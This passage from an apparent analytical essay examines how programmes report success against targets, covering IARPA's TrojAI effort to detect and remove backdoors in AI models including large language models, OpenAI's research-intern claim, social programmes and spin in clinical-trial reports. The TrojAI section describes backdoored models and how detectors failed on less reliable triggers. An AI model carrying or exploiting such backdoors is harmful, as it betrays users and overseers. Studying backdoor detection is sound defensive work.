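By the Round 1 threshold, this team would have passed on the test set every time but failed on the held-out models in Round 2. It submitted the Round 2 software four days before the organisers moved on. These figures cover only the submissions one team chose to share, and another team may have done better, so they don't show whether the programme as a whole would have passed.

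The programme then grew beyond traffic signs. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists more than two dozen datasets up to December 2024, covering language, object detection, game-playing agents, malware and large language models.

### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI also "eventually" replaced cross-entropy with ROC-AUC as its main measure, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen poisoned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

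The organisers' reason was that the early detectors often gave the right answer with the wrong level of confidence. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and they had learned to avoid extreme answers so that no single mistake would hurt their score too much. The organisers wanted them to work on telling poisoned models from clean ones instead. In the invented example, one detector passes on cross-entropy and the other fails, but both score 0.90 on ROC-AUC because they separate the two kinds of model equally well.

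It's a good reason, and Reese and colleagues disclose the change. They give no date for it, though, and their accounts differ slightly. In the methods chapter they describe a switch to ROC-AUC as the primary measure, but in the conclusions the switch is to "both Cross-Entropy and ROC-AUC".

The bigger problem is that the old pass threshold has no meaning on the new scale, and the section explaining the change doesn't set a new one. Applying the 2019 rule to ROC-AUC would set the threshold at 0.75, halfway between random guessing and a perfect score. Both submissions that missed the Round 1 criterion on held-out models scored about 0.895 on ROC-AUC, so they would have passed easily. Nobody proposed a threshold of 0.75, and it would probably have been too low to be useful. But without any threshold, readers can tell from a leaderboard which team came first but not whether its result was good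 enough.

ROC-AUC also does not depend on how rare Trojans are. If 20 models in 1,000 are poisoned, the 2% rate the call for proposals envisaged for some stages, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will raise 116 alarms, of which 98 are false. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.90 whether Trojans were in 2% of models or half of them. Reese and colleagues write that false positives "remained a persistent challenge throughout the program".

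Detectors with perfect scores did not always perform well on other models. In a 2024 round on large language models, the best submissions from four teams scored 1.0. Every poisoned model in the official test set responded to its trigger more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the results varied widely. In the worst case, a detector that had scored 1.0 did little better than guessing. Results were better in a similar experiment on an earlier question-answering round, where the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that its scores apply only to the dataset used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

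For the last part of the programme, in which teams tried to remove Trojans as well as detect them, the organisers devised a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the Trojan's success rate removed) × (share of the model's ability retained)

A score of 1 means that the Trojan is gone and the model works as well as before. The best score in Reese and colleagues' example leaderboard for language models is 0.52. Their explanation of the measure includes no pass threshold, so 0.52 could be a respectable first attempt or a failure.

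### TrojAI's claim of success

Reese and colleagues end their conclusions by writing that TrojAI "has been successful in achieving its core objectives", after writing earlier that the programme "proved the capabilities of these tools to assist in securing AI systems". The concluding chapter does not list the objectives with a result for each, or compare the rounds with the goal of halving the loss from guessing. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's public page, describes the goal as software that can "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed", but gives no numerical targets for speed, accuracy or robustness.

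The same report acknowledges what the programme didn't achieve. Complete removal of a Trojan is "still unsolved", and defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean. A method that works on images often fails on language. The report calls large language models "a security crisis", because the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Taken literally, that last claim means the programme's goal is out of reach for the models people now use most.

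Reese and colleagues put these admissions in the executive summary, some of them in headings. The full report would not surprise someone who had read only the summary, so this is not selective emphasis. But they don't explain how they get from those findings to "successful". They could reasonably have argued that the field had changed since 2019, when nobody was writing targets for today's language models, and that a research programme succeeds by mapping a problem even if it can't solve it. They make part of this argument in their account of how AI developed over the period, but they never state it as a rule for judging the programme.

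Kristopher Reese, the programme manager and first author of the report, had given a different kind of evidence in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* while the work was finishing. He cited just over 150 publications and the use of TrojAI's data by outside researchers, including a team at the Alan Turing Institute. The use of this public data by others is a real benefit. But the number of publications measures activity, and it would have been just as high if every paper had reported that detection failed.

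### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's target had a deadline but no numerical threshold. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information reported a similar prediction from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Neither remark specified a test, a success rate or a list of tasks. OpenAI also had a more ambitious goal of a full AI researcher by March 2028, but Altman said the company would still have to "define what that means", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

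In March 2026, halfway to the deadline, Pachocki gave a more specific description of the intern. According to The Decoder, he said people could delegate work to it that would otherwise take someone a few days. Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, a second-hand account of the same interview, instead describes a system that handles small research problems by itself.

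OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By then the intern was a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The time scale had stayed the same since March, but "well-defined" and "under human direction" were new. Delegating a task could mean handing it over and coming back for the result, or supervising every step. The new wording may only have made explicit what Pachocki had always meant, but it also made the goal easier to reach. Because nobody had published a criterion in 2025, an outsider can't tell whether the change is better described as clarifying the goal or relaxing it.

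OpenAI doesn't say which measurement decided the matter. Several of its figures measure activity. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. These are large changes in how people work, but agents producing useless code would also raise both figures. OpenAI concedes that its data on code and experiments are "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret", and it doesn't expect the pace of research to increase as much as they do.

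The figures on task completion are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks set by its researchers, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

That share covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents failed, with or without help. Four to eight hours is about one working day, while the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI writes that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. This suggests that longer tasks would need at least as much help, but its text gives no figure for them.

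A system that needs frequent correction can still meet the September definition, because the definition includes human direction and human interns need correcting too. OpenAI was also more open than it had to be. It volunteered the intervention rate, called its measurements preliminary, and argued that the law should require companies to publish such data. But its verdict is weak because it published no clear pass threshold in advance. A rule as simple as "completes 70% of three-day tasks with no more than one intervention", published in October 2025, would have let readers check the claim, and OpenAI's own data on interventions suggest that it could have measured this.

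In *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), Gear Live complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result, though Gear Live thought the metrics were probably accurate. Engadget attributed the claim to OpenAI in its headline, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* stated it as fact and gave the intervention rate much further down.

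### Troubled Families: every box ticked

Unlike OpenAI, the English social programme Troubled Families had published criteria, and it met nearly all of them. In December 2011 Prime Minister David Cameron promised to turn around the lives of 120,000 families by the end of that parliament, in 2015. The government published its definition of success in 2012. A family counted as "turned around" either if its children were attending school and its members had cut their crime and anti-social behaviour by set percentages, or if an adult had left out-of-work benefits for a steady job. Councils reported their own results, and the government paid them for each success.

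In 2015 ministers claimed a success rate of about 99%, which matched what councils had reported under the programme's own criteria. The national evaluation, which Day, Bryson and colleagues published in October 2016, compared families in the programme with similar families outside it. It found no consistent evidence that the programme had made a significant difference to employment, school attendance, offending or the other outcomes it examined.

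Both findings can be true. The payment criteria recorded whether a family's circumstances had improved, while the evaluation estimated whether they had improved more than they would have without the programme. Families tend to enter such a programme when things are at their worst, so many would have improved without it. A child can return to school or a parent find a job for reasons unrelated to a council's key worker. A 99% success rate with no comparison group is therefore compatible with a large effect or with none. Such a high rate should perhaps have worried ministers, since hardly any programme for families with several serious problems at once works for nearly all of them.

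Louise Casey, who had run the programme, told MPs that the researchers had not given enough weight to the limits of their data, which came from councils and varied in quality. Poor data can hide a real effect, so the evaluation didn't prove that the programme was useless. But it would be much harder to explain how poor data could hide success on the scale the government had claimed. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the phrase "turned around" was misleading, because it described short-term results that triggered a payment rather than lasting change in people's lives.

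### The Millennium Villages: effects without targets

The Millennium Villages Project's effects looked better than its record of meeting its targets. From 2005 to 2015 the project paid for farming, health, education and infrastructure at ten rural sites in sub-Saharan Africa. It aimed to meet the Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations had drawn up around 2000 with a deadline of 2015.

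Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues published the final evaluation, *The Millennium Villages Project*, in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018. They compared the project's villages with similar villages on 40 outcomes and found statistically significant differences in the project's favour on 30. They also found that the project had met about a third of the targets specified in advance. They began their interpretation with the favourable effects, which they had found in every area the goals covered.

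The project's villages did better than similar villages on 30 of 40 outcomes but missed two-thirds of the project's targets. This is possible because a village can improve faster than its neighbours and still fall short of an ambitious goal. A donor who wants to know whether the money did any good should look at the comparison with similar villages, while a government that was told the project would achieve the goals should look at the targets. Since the project had promised to achieve the goals, there is a strong case for putting the targets first.

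The evaluation reported both results in its abstract, but it had no rule for weighing them against each other or for weighing one outcome against another. The average effect favours the project, but the evaluation found no significant effect on poverty as measured by household consumption, and reducing extreme poverty was the first of the Millennium Development Goals. The estimated effects are also less certain than the comparisons with fixed targets, because they depend on comparison villages that the evaluators had to choose in retrospect. Some of the differences between villages may be older than the project.

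### Self-ratings at the World Bank

Four cases can't show how often reports depart from their targets. Journalists, MPs and researchers take an interest in a programme when its headline and results seem to disagree, and have less to write about when it met its targets and reported them plainly. The cases also leave out programmes that never published a target, where the problem may be worse but is harder to detect. Estimating how common the problem is would require comparing headlines with results for every programme in a defined group, or for a random sample.

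The World Bank comes closer to this than most institutions because it routinely collects two ratings for the same projects. When a project ends, the staff responsible for it write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale, from highly satisfactory to highly unsatisfactory. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which answers to the board and not to management, then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The Bank calls the difference between the two ratings the "disconnect". The ratings usually agree, but when they differ, the independent rating is more often the lower one.

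Some of that gap may be honest disagreement. The staff know their project better than a reviewer does and may have seen benefits they couldn't document, while the reviewer can credit only what the evidence supports. Optimism and the wish for a good record probably also explain some of the gap, but the ratings alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

Agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. In most of the independent reviews, evaluators work mainly from the completion report and other project documents, without visiting the site. They can notice when a conclusion goes further than the evidence in the report, but they will often miss a problem that the staff left out. They visit a smaller number of projects for a fuller assessment, which tests the original rating better but is too expensive to do for every project.

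## How often reports play down missed outcomes, and what readers conclude

Clinical trials offer the best evidence on how often reports play down a missed target. Most have a stated primary outcome that outsiders can look up, and medical journals print trial results in a standard order, from abstract to conclusion. A reviewer can collect the trials in a field that missed their primary outcome and check whether each paper reports the miss in its abstract and conclusion.

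In most of these surveys, a miss means that patients who got the new treatment did not do significantly better than the others, usually because the p-value was 0.05 or more. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing. After a miss, the authors can't present the benefit as established, though the treatment may still work, since a small trial can easily fail to detect a real benefit.

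### Surveys of trials that missed

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) introduced the method that most later surveys have copied. The team went through 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and kept the 72 whose clearly named primary outcome was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each report, section by section, against a standard form.

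Spin was more common where authors interpreted their results than where they reported them. In abstracts, it appeared in 38% of results sections and 58% of conclusions. In the main text, it appeared in 29% of results sections, 43% of discussions and 50% of conclusions. It also appeared in 18% of titles. In 17 of the 72 abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with how effective the treatment was.

Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied the method to heart trials published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017. Of the 93 trials that missed their primary outcome, 57% had spin in the abstract and 67% had it in the main text.

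Most of that spin was mild. Khan and colleagues graded the spin in a conclusion "high" only if the conclusion left out the missed outcome, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. A conclusion that acknowledged the missed outcome but still emphasised the favourable results could be graded "low". Two other surveys used similar grades. *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 trials of treatments for foot, leg and pressure ulcers, one of which had no abstract. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) examined 52 cancer trials that had tried and failed to show that a new treatment was no worse than an existing one.

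| Survey | Abstracts | Any spin in the conclusion | High-level spin in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues, general medicine | 72 | 58% | 33% |
| Lockyer and colleagues, wound care | 27 | 59% | 22% |
| Ito and colleagues, cancer | 52 | 63% | 15% |
| Khan and colleagues, heart disease | 93 | 44% | 5% |

The share of conclusions with any spin is fairly similar across the four surveys, but the share with high-level spin ranges from one in twenty to one in three. This is partly because Ito and colleagues graded spin as "high" only when authors also recommended the treatment. Even so, someone who hears that more than half of abstracts contain spin will probably imagine worse spin than the typical heart trial contains.

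*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Of the 22 trials that missed their primary outcome, 14 had spin. That is 64%, in line with the older surveys, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Across all 71 trials, 25 (35%) had spin, and in 12 (17%) the authors emphasised secondary outcomes. The lower overall rate of spin doesn't show an improvement, because 46 of the trials had met their primary outcome, which left their authors much less bad news to play down.

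Almost all the myeloma reports discussed the primary outcome in their results section. Singstock and colleagues judged that 63 of the 71 conclusions agreed with the primary result, so at least 17 of the 25 reports with spin must have had conclusions that agreed with it. Their authors mostly presented a disappointing result alongside more favorable material, and rarely hid a result or stated a false one.

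### The tactics

The table below applies the main tactics identified in these surveys to an invented trial of a headache drug. The trial's primary outcome was the number of headache days a month, which was not significantly lower with the drug than with a placebo.

| Tactic | What the authors might write | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Stress a secondary outcome | "Patients on the drug slept better" | With enough outcomes, one will probably succeed by luck |
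| Stress a subgroup | "The drug worked in women under 40" | The authors could have divided the patients in many other ways |
| Compare patients with their earlier selves | "Patients on the drug had four fewer headache days than before" | Patients on the placebo had almost four fewer too |
| Change who counts | "The drug worked in patients who took every dose" | Patients who feel better may be more likely to keep taking it |
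| Claim equivalence | "The drug works as well as existing treatments" | The trial may have been too small to detect a difference |
| Rule out harm | "The drug did not increase side effects" | The trial may have been too small to detect those as well |
| Use optimistic language | "There was an encouraging trend" | It makes a miss sound like a near success |
| Blame the design | "A longer trial would have shown the benefit" | It assumes that there is a benefit to find |

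In the abstracts of the heart trials, the most common tactic in the results section was stressing a secondary outcome (14% of abstracts), then stressing a subgroup (11%) and comparing patients' results with their own earlier results (9%). None of the authors changed which patients they counted. In the myeloma trials, the most common tactic was optimistic language, at 28%, and 11 of the 25 reports with spin combined two or more tactics.

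Singstock and colleagues give the example of a myeloma trial that changed its design midway and so could not properly assess its primary outcome, the time patients lived without their cancer getting worse. The abstract put the response rate first, at 51.7%, and called the treatment "encouraging". Patients typically went 4.4 months before their cancer progressed or they died. In another trial, the groups did not differ significantly on the same outcome (p = 0.477). If the treatments were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The report cited imbalances between the groups and immature survival data, and still described the treatment as an important option.

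These explanations are sometimes correct. A trial can fail because it was too short or because sicker patients happened to end up in one group. But the authors would probably not have looked for such flaws if the trial had succeeded.

Claims of equivalence are harder to spot because they sound modest. According to Chiu and colleagues, several surveys found that claiming equivalence was the most common tactic. Suppose 50 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 50 of 100 on the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points worse to 14 points better, so the new drug could still be much worse. Claims that a drug causes no harm have the same flaw. If none of 50 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

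Researchers need a non-inferiority trial to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one. They set in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin, and the trial succeeds only if its results rule out a greater loss. A rule-out threshold in AI safety testing works the same way.

All 52 cancer trials in Ito and colleagues' survey failed to confirm that the treatment was no worse than the comparison treatment, and 39 of them (75%) had spin somewhere in the report. In eight abstracts, the authors recommended the treatment without mentioning this failure. In six, they based their claim of benefit on safety alone. Better safety is often the reason for running such a trial, but the trial also has to show that patients don't give up too much effectiveness to get it.

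Studies that don't assign treatments at random need a separate list of spin tactics, and *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) provides one. The most common tactic was causal language, which Chiu and colleagues report in 53% of the 128 abstracts. An author who writes that a treatment "increases" survival, when the study shows only that treated patients lived longer, makes the same mistake as ministers who credited the Troubled Families programme whenever a family's circumstances improved.

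### Why the rates differ

Across the 31 surveys that measured how common spin was, Chiu and colleagues found rates from under 10% to 100%. Much of that variation arises because the surveys covered different kinds of study. Some covered trials like the 72 that Boutron and colleagues examined, which were designed to show that a treatment was better but missed their primary outcome. In those surveys, the median rate was about 60% for both abstracts and main texts, and the rates for abstracts ranged from 40% to 68%.

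Later surveys of such trials fall outside that range. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reported spin in 78% of abstracts, while *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reported it in only a third. Specialty can't fully explain the variation, because *Evaluation of "Spin" in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* reported a rate of 27% in 66 cardiology trials, less than half of what Khan and colleagues found in the same field. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The two teams either chose different kinds of trial or disagreed about what counts as spin.

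Reviewers do disagree about that. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between their two reviewers with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the reviewers agreed completely, and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would produce. For the results sections of abstracts, kappa was 0.64. The reviewers found spin in 41% of those sections, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.64 therefore means the reviewers agreed on about 83% of the abstracts and settled the rest, roughly one in six, by discussion or by asking a colleague. That is respectable agreement for a judgement about tone, but two teams that never talked to each other could easily disagree more often.

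Only two of the 34 surveys and document studies that Chiu and colleagues examined hid the authors, funders or journals from the reviewers. A reviewer who expects a drug company to exaggerate may read its abstracts less charitably.

How often spin is found also depends on how it is defined. *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials*, which covered gum treatment and heart disease, counted a failure to define primary and secondary outcomes as a type of spin in itself, and 11 of its 14 reports had this failure. Most teams would have called it poor reporting rather than spin.

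When a survey counts a report as having spin if at least one section does, checking more sections gives more chances to find it. Khan and colleagues checked two sections of each abstract and three of each main text, which may partly explain why they found a higher rate in main texts.

Critics of significance testing object that a p-value of 0.06 is hardly different from one of 0.04, yet a reviewer would count "promising" as spin after the first and not after the second. Lockyer and colleagues accept that nobody should judge a trial by the 0.05 cut-off alone, and say they used it because the trials' own authors did. Authors can also make the opposite error. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covered 120 treatment comparisons from trials whose authors did not claim a difference between treatments. In 54% of the comparisons, the authors concluded that there was no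 benefit, which is more than a non-significant result can show. For many of these trials, an accurate conclusion would be that they didn't settle the question.

The evidence that commercial sponsorship increases spin is weak. Chiu and colleagues combined seven surveys covering 1,110 studies and found that spin was 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies as in others, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.34. Khan and colleagues found no link with funding either. Ito and colleagues found less spin in trials with commercial funding, while the few industry-funded wound-care trials had more. Academics who own no shares in a company still have grants, careers and years of work at stake. A missed primary outcome is the factor that recurs across surveys. After allowing for funding and other differences, Singstock and colleagues estimated that the odds of spin were 85% lower in trials that met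 their primary outcome, though the interval ran from 30% to 97%.

### Trials with no named primary outcome

Of the 132 wound-care trials Lockyer and colleagues found, 43 (about a third) did not name a single primary outcome. The reviewers couldn't tell whether these trials had missed their primary outcome, so they looked at which results appeared in the abstract.

The reports of these trials included a median of nine outcomes in the main text and three in the abstract. At least one non-significant result appeared in 74% of the main texts but in only 28% of the abstracts. A claim that the treatment helped appeared in 37 abstracts (86%), and in 15 of those the only support was non-significant results or results with no statistical test.

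An abstract has to leave something out, so a fall from nine outcomes to three is not suspicious, but the choice of which three to keep is more revealing. In 26 reports, the main text had both significant and non-significant results. Of their abstracts, 16 included a significant result, but only 8 included a non-significant one. Lockyer and colleagues did not check the trials' original plans, so some authors may have put their most important outcomes in the abstract, and those happened to be the significant ones. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

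### Experiments on readers

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin misleads readers, using 300 clinicians with experience of running or reviewing research. They selected published abstracts with spin in the conclusion, all from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. Each clinician read one randomly chosen abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

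Clinicians who read the original version, which contained spin, rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is small, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero. It is still notable because these readers write such abstracts themselves. They also rated the trials with spin as 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong and been swayed anyway.

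The effect on patients was larger. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments, each with 300 members of Inspire, an online community of patients and carers. Each participant read one news story about a drug, either close to its published form or rewritten without spin, and then rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

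| Type of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

When reports contained spin, readers rated a drug tested only in a laboratory or on animals slightly higher than one tested in a randomised trial. The largest difference between versions with and without spin was 2.3 points, or about 0.9 of a standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the version with spin would give a higher rating than a random reader of the version without it about three times in four.

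These figures probably overstate the effect of spin alone. Besides toning the stories down, the researchers changed every headline, cut or altered expert interviews in 18 of the 30 stories, and added cautions to all of them. For example, the standard caution for a laboratory study was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells ever win approval for patients. Part of the gap must come from readers learning such facts. The researchers had also chosen widely shared stories, and where several covered the same study, they took the one with the most spin.

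The participants were unusual as well. The team invited 80,763 people to get 900 usable responses, mostly from women over 50. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it can't show that other readers would respond the same way.

A third team found no such effect. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* describes the DOCTOR trial, in which 567 Japanese primary-care physicians read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The two groups did not differ significantly in how beneficial they thought the treatment was. The researchers made sure both versions stated the primary result clearly, so the physicians could check the conclusion against the numbers just above it.

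The experiments suggest that spin has the most effect on readers who can't see the result behind it. The physicians in Japan were shown the primary result, the cancer clinicians read an ordinary abstract, and the patients read a news story with few numbers. Boutron and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gap between their two studies, but also note that clinicians have more practice at reading research. Nobody has separated these two explanations by giving the same readers different amounts of information.

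The experiments also measured opinions rather than decisions, and a clinician who rates a drug 0.71 points higher may never prescribe it. Chiu and colleagues found only one study that looked at real decisions. It compared published articles on 16 trials of antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Three of the articles put a favourable spin on trials that the FDA, which had much more information than an abstract provides, had judged questionable or negative.

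### Asking authors to remove spin

Ghannad, Yang and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, of an editorial request to remove spin from the conclusions of abstracts. The request "showed no significant effect", in the words of the paper's title. The *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* covered the trial under the headline *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature*. The headline is fair because the trial set out to reduce spin and couldn't show that it had, but a non-significant result can't prove that such requests never help.

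The failure is not very surprising, because an author who believes in a treatment will assume that a general request to avoid spin applies to other people. A specific instruction, such as "state the primary result in the first sentence of the conclusion", would be harder to misread and easier for an editor to enforce. Journals could also have authors commit to their outcomes in advance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found spin in 48% of acupuncture trials registered in advance and 65% of unregistered ones, but with about 26 trials in each group, the gap could easily be chance.

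### How far this applies to AI reports

A developer's model report can contain dozens of measures, is seldom peer reviewed and often has no stated primary outcome. Reviewers therefore can't collect all the reports that missed a primary outcome and calculate a rate of spin, as they can for trials. The percentages from medicine are very weak evidence of how common spin is in model reports.

The causes of spin in clinical trial reports are more likely to apply to model reports than the rates are. The wound-care trials with no primary outcome are the closest match, because they also produced more results than would fit in a summary, with no prior commitment about which to include. Summaries of model reports probably favour good results for the same reason. A survey could check this by comparing the share of unfavourable results in each summary with the share in the full report.

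More than half of the abstracts in Khan and colleagues' survey had spin, even though the journals all have high standards and experienced reviewers. The lack of peer review for AI developers' reports may therefore matter less than one would expect. But the surveys covered only published articles, so they can't show how much spin reviewers had already removed. Without peer review, AI developers' reports could be considerably worse.

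For danger thresholds, the tactics to watch for are claims of equivalence or of having ruled out harm. A developer who tests a new model on a few dozen questions and reports "no significant increase" in a dangerous skill makes the same mistake as a drug company that calls a pill safe because none of 50 patients fell ill. Ito and colleagues' survey suggests that this mistake is common even among researchers who had fixed a margin in advance and knew that the burden of proof was on them.

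Specialists who read a whole model report are in roughly the same position as the Japanese physicians, because they can check the summary against the figures. People who read about the model in the news are closer to the patients on Inspire. When TNW repeated OpenAI's mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores in its launch coverage, its readers could not have spotted the mismatch. But patients may badly want a drug to work, while many readers start out suspicious of a company that vouches for its own product and may discount what it tells them. A randomised trial could measure how much the summary sways readers by giving two groups the same results with different summaries and asking each whether the model had reached its danger threshold.

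## Whether fixing outcomes in advance changes what is reported

The editors asked authors to remove spin after the authors had seen their results and written their conclusions. Pre-registration happens earlier, before anyone knows which outcomes will be disappointing. According to Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, gives a study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. Researchers can add an analysis plan, which also fixes the statistical test, who counts as a participant, and how to handle dropouts.

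A register entry can change a published report only if someone compares the two and an unexplained difference has consequences for the authors, such as a correction or a rejected paper. The register only provides a dated commitment. That may help researchers who have forgotten, three years into a trial, which outcome they put first, but it won't deter anyone who expects nobody to look.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

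Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier teams had.

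The suggested explanation is that the earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the point of the trial. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related outcome. If the later researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, they could have reported about half of their trials as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

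But the two groups differ in date as well as registration, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference in results. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo use had barely changed (60% of trials before, 64% after), which makes it unlikely that the later drugs were compared against stronger treatments. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials.

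The kind of outcome measured also changed, but this doesn't explain the fall. About half of the earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to affect than the number of deaths. Even among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

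The timing of the registrations is a more serious problem. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as starting before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so those teams must have registered after their trials began, though before publication. Registration could still have constrained them if they hadn't yet seen any results, but that is a weaker commitment than registration is supposed to provide. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't show cause. The fall is much too large to be chance, but registration may account for only part of it.

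### Registered reports and analysis plans

Some psychology journals use a stricter procedure called a registered report. The journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers have any results. Reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers presented as hypothesis tests. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison, because only 90% would be supported if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

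Honest reporting may not explain the whole gap. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often attempt because they doubt the original finding, and authors may choose the format for ideas they expect to fail. Even so, only half of the registered reports on new questions supported their first hypothesis. The format holds authors to their plans, but it also guarantees publication for studies with disappointing results, which might otherwise never have appeared, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

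Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of the plan itself in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They gathered 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and looked for signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant). Without selection, the number of results should change smoothly across the significance threshold, so an excess just on the significant side suggests that authors or journals have been selecting which results to report.

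The registered trials showed about as much p-hacking as the unregistered ones, but those that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. This makes sense, because a registry entry like "effect on household income" is as loose as "could read a set text aloud", and an economist can still decide later whether to count gifts. Economists who write detailed plans may already be more careful, so the difference doesn't prove that the plans reduced p-hacking. But it does suggest that registration alone achieves little.

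### COMPare's letters to the journals

For COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and declare any change, so they had nominally agreed to enforce it. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guideline.

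Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without saying that they were new.

COMPare counted a missing secondary outcome, or a measurement taken in a different week, as a discrepancy and did not judge whether it affected the conclusion, so its results do not show that 87% of the trials were misleading. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* reviewed articles the team had criticised and said they found nothing to justify a correction or a warning to readers. It is more worrying that 13 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

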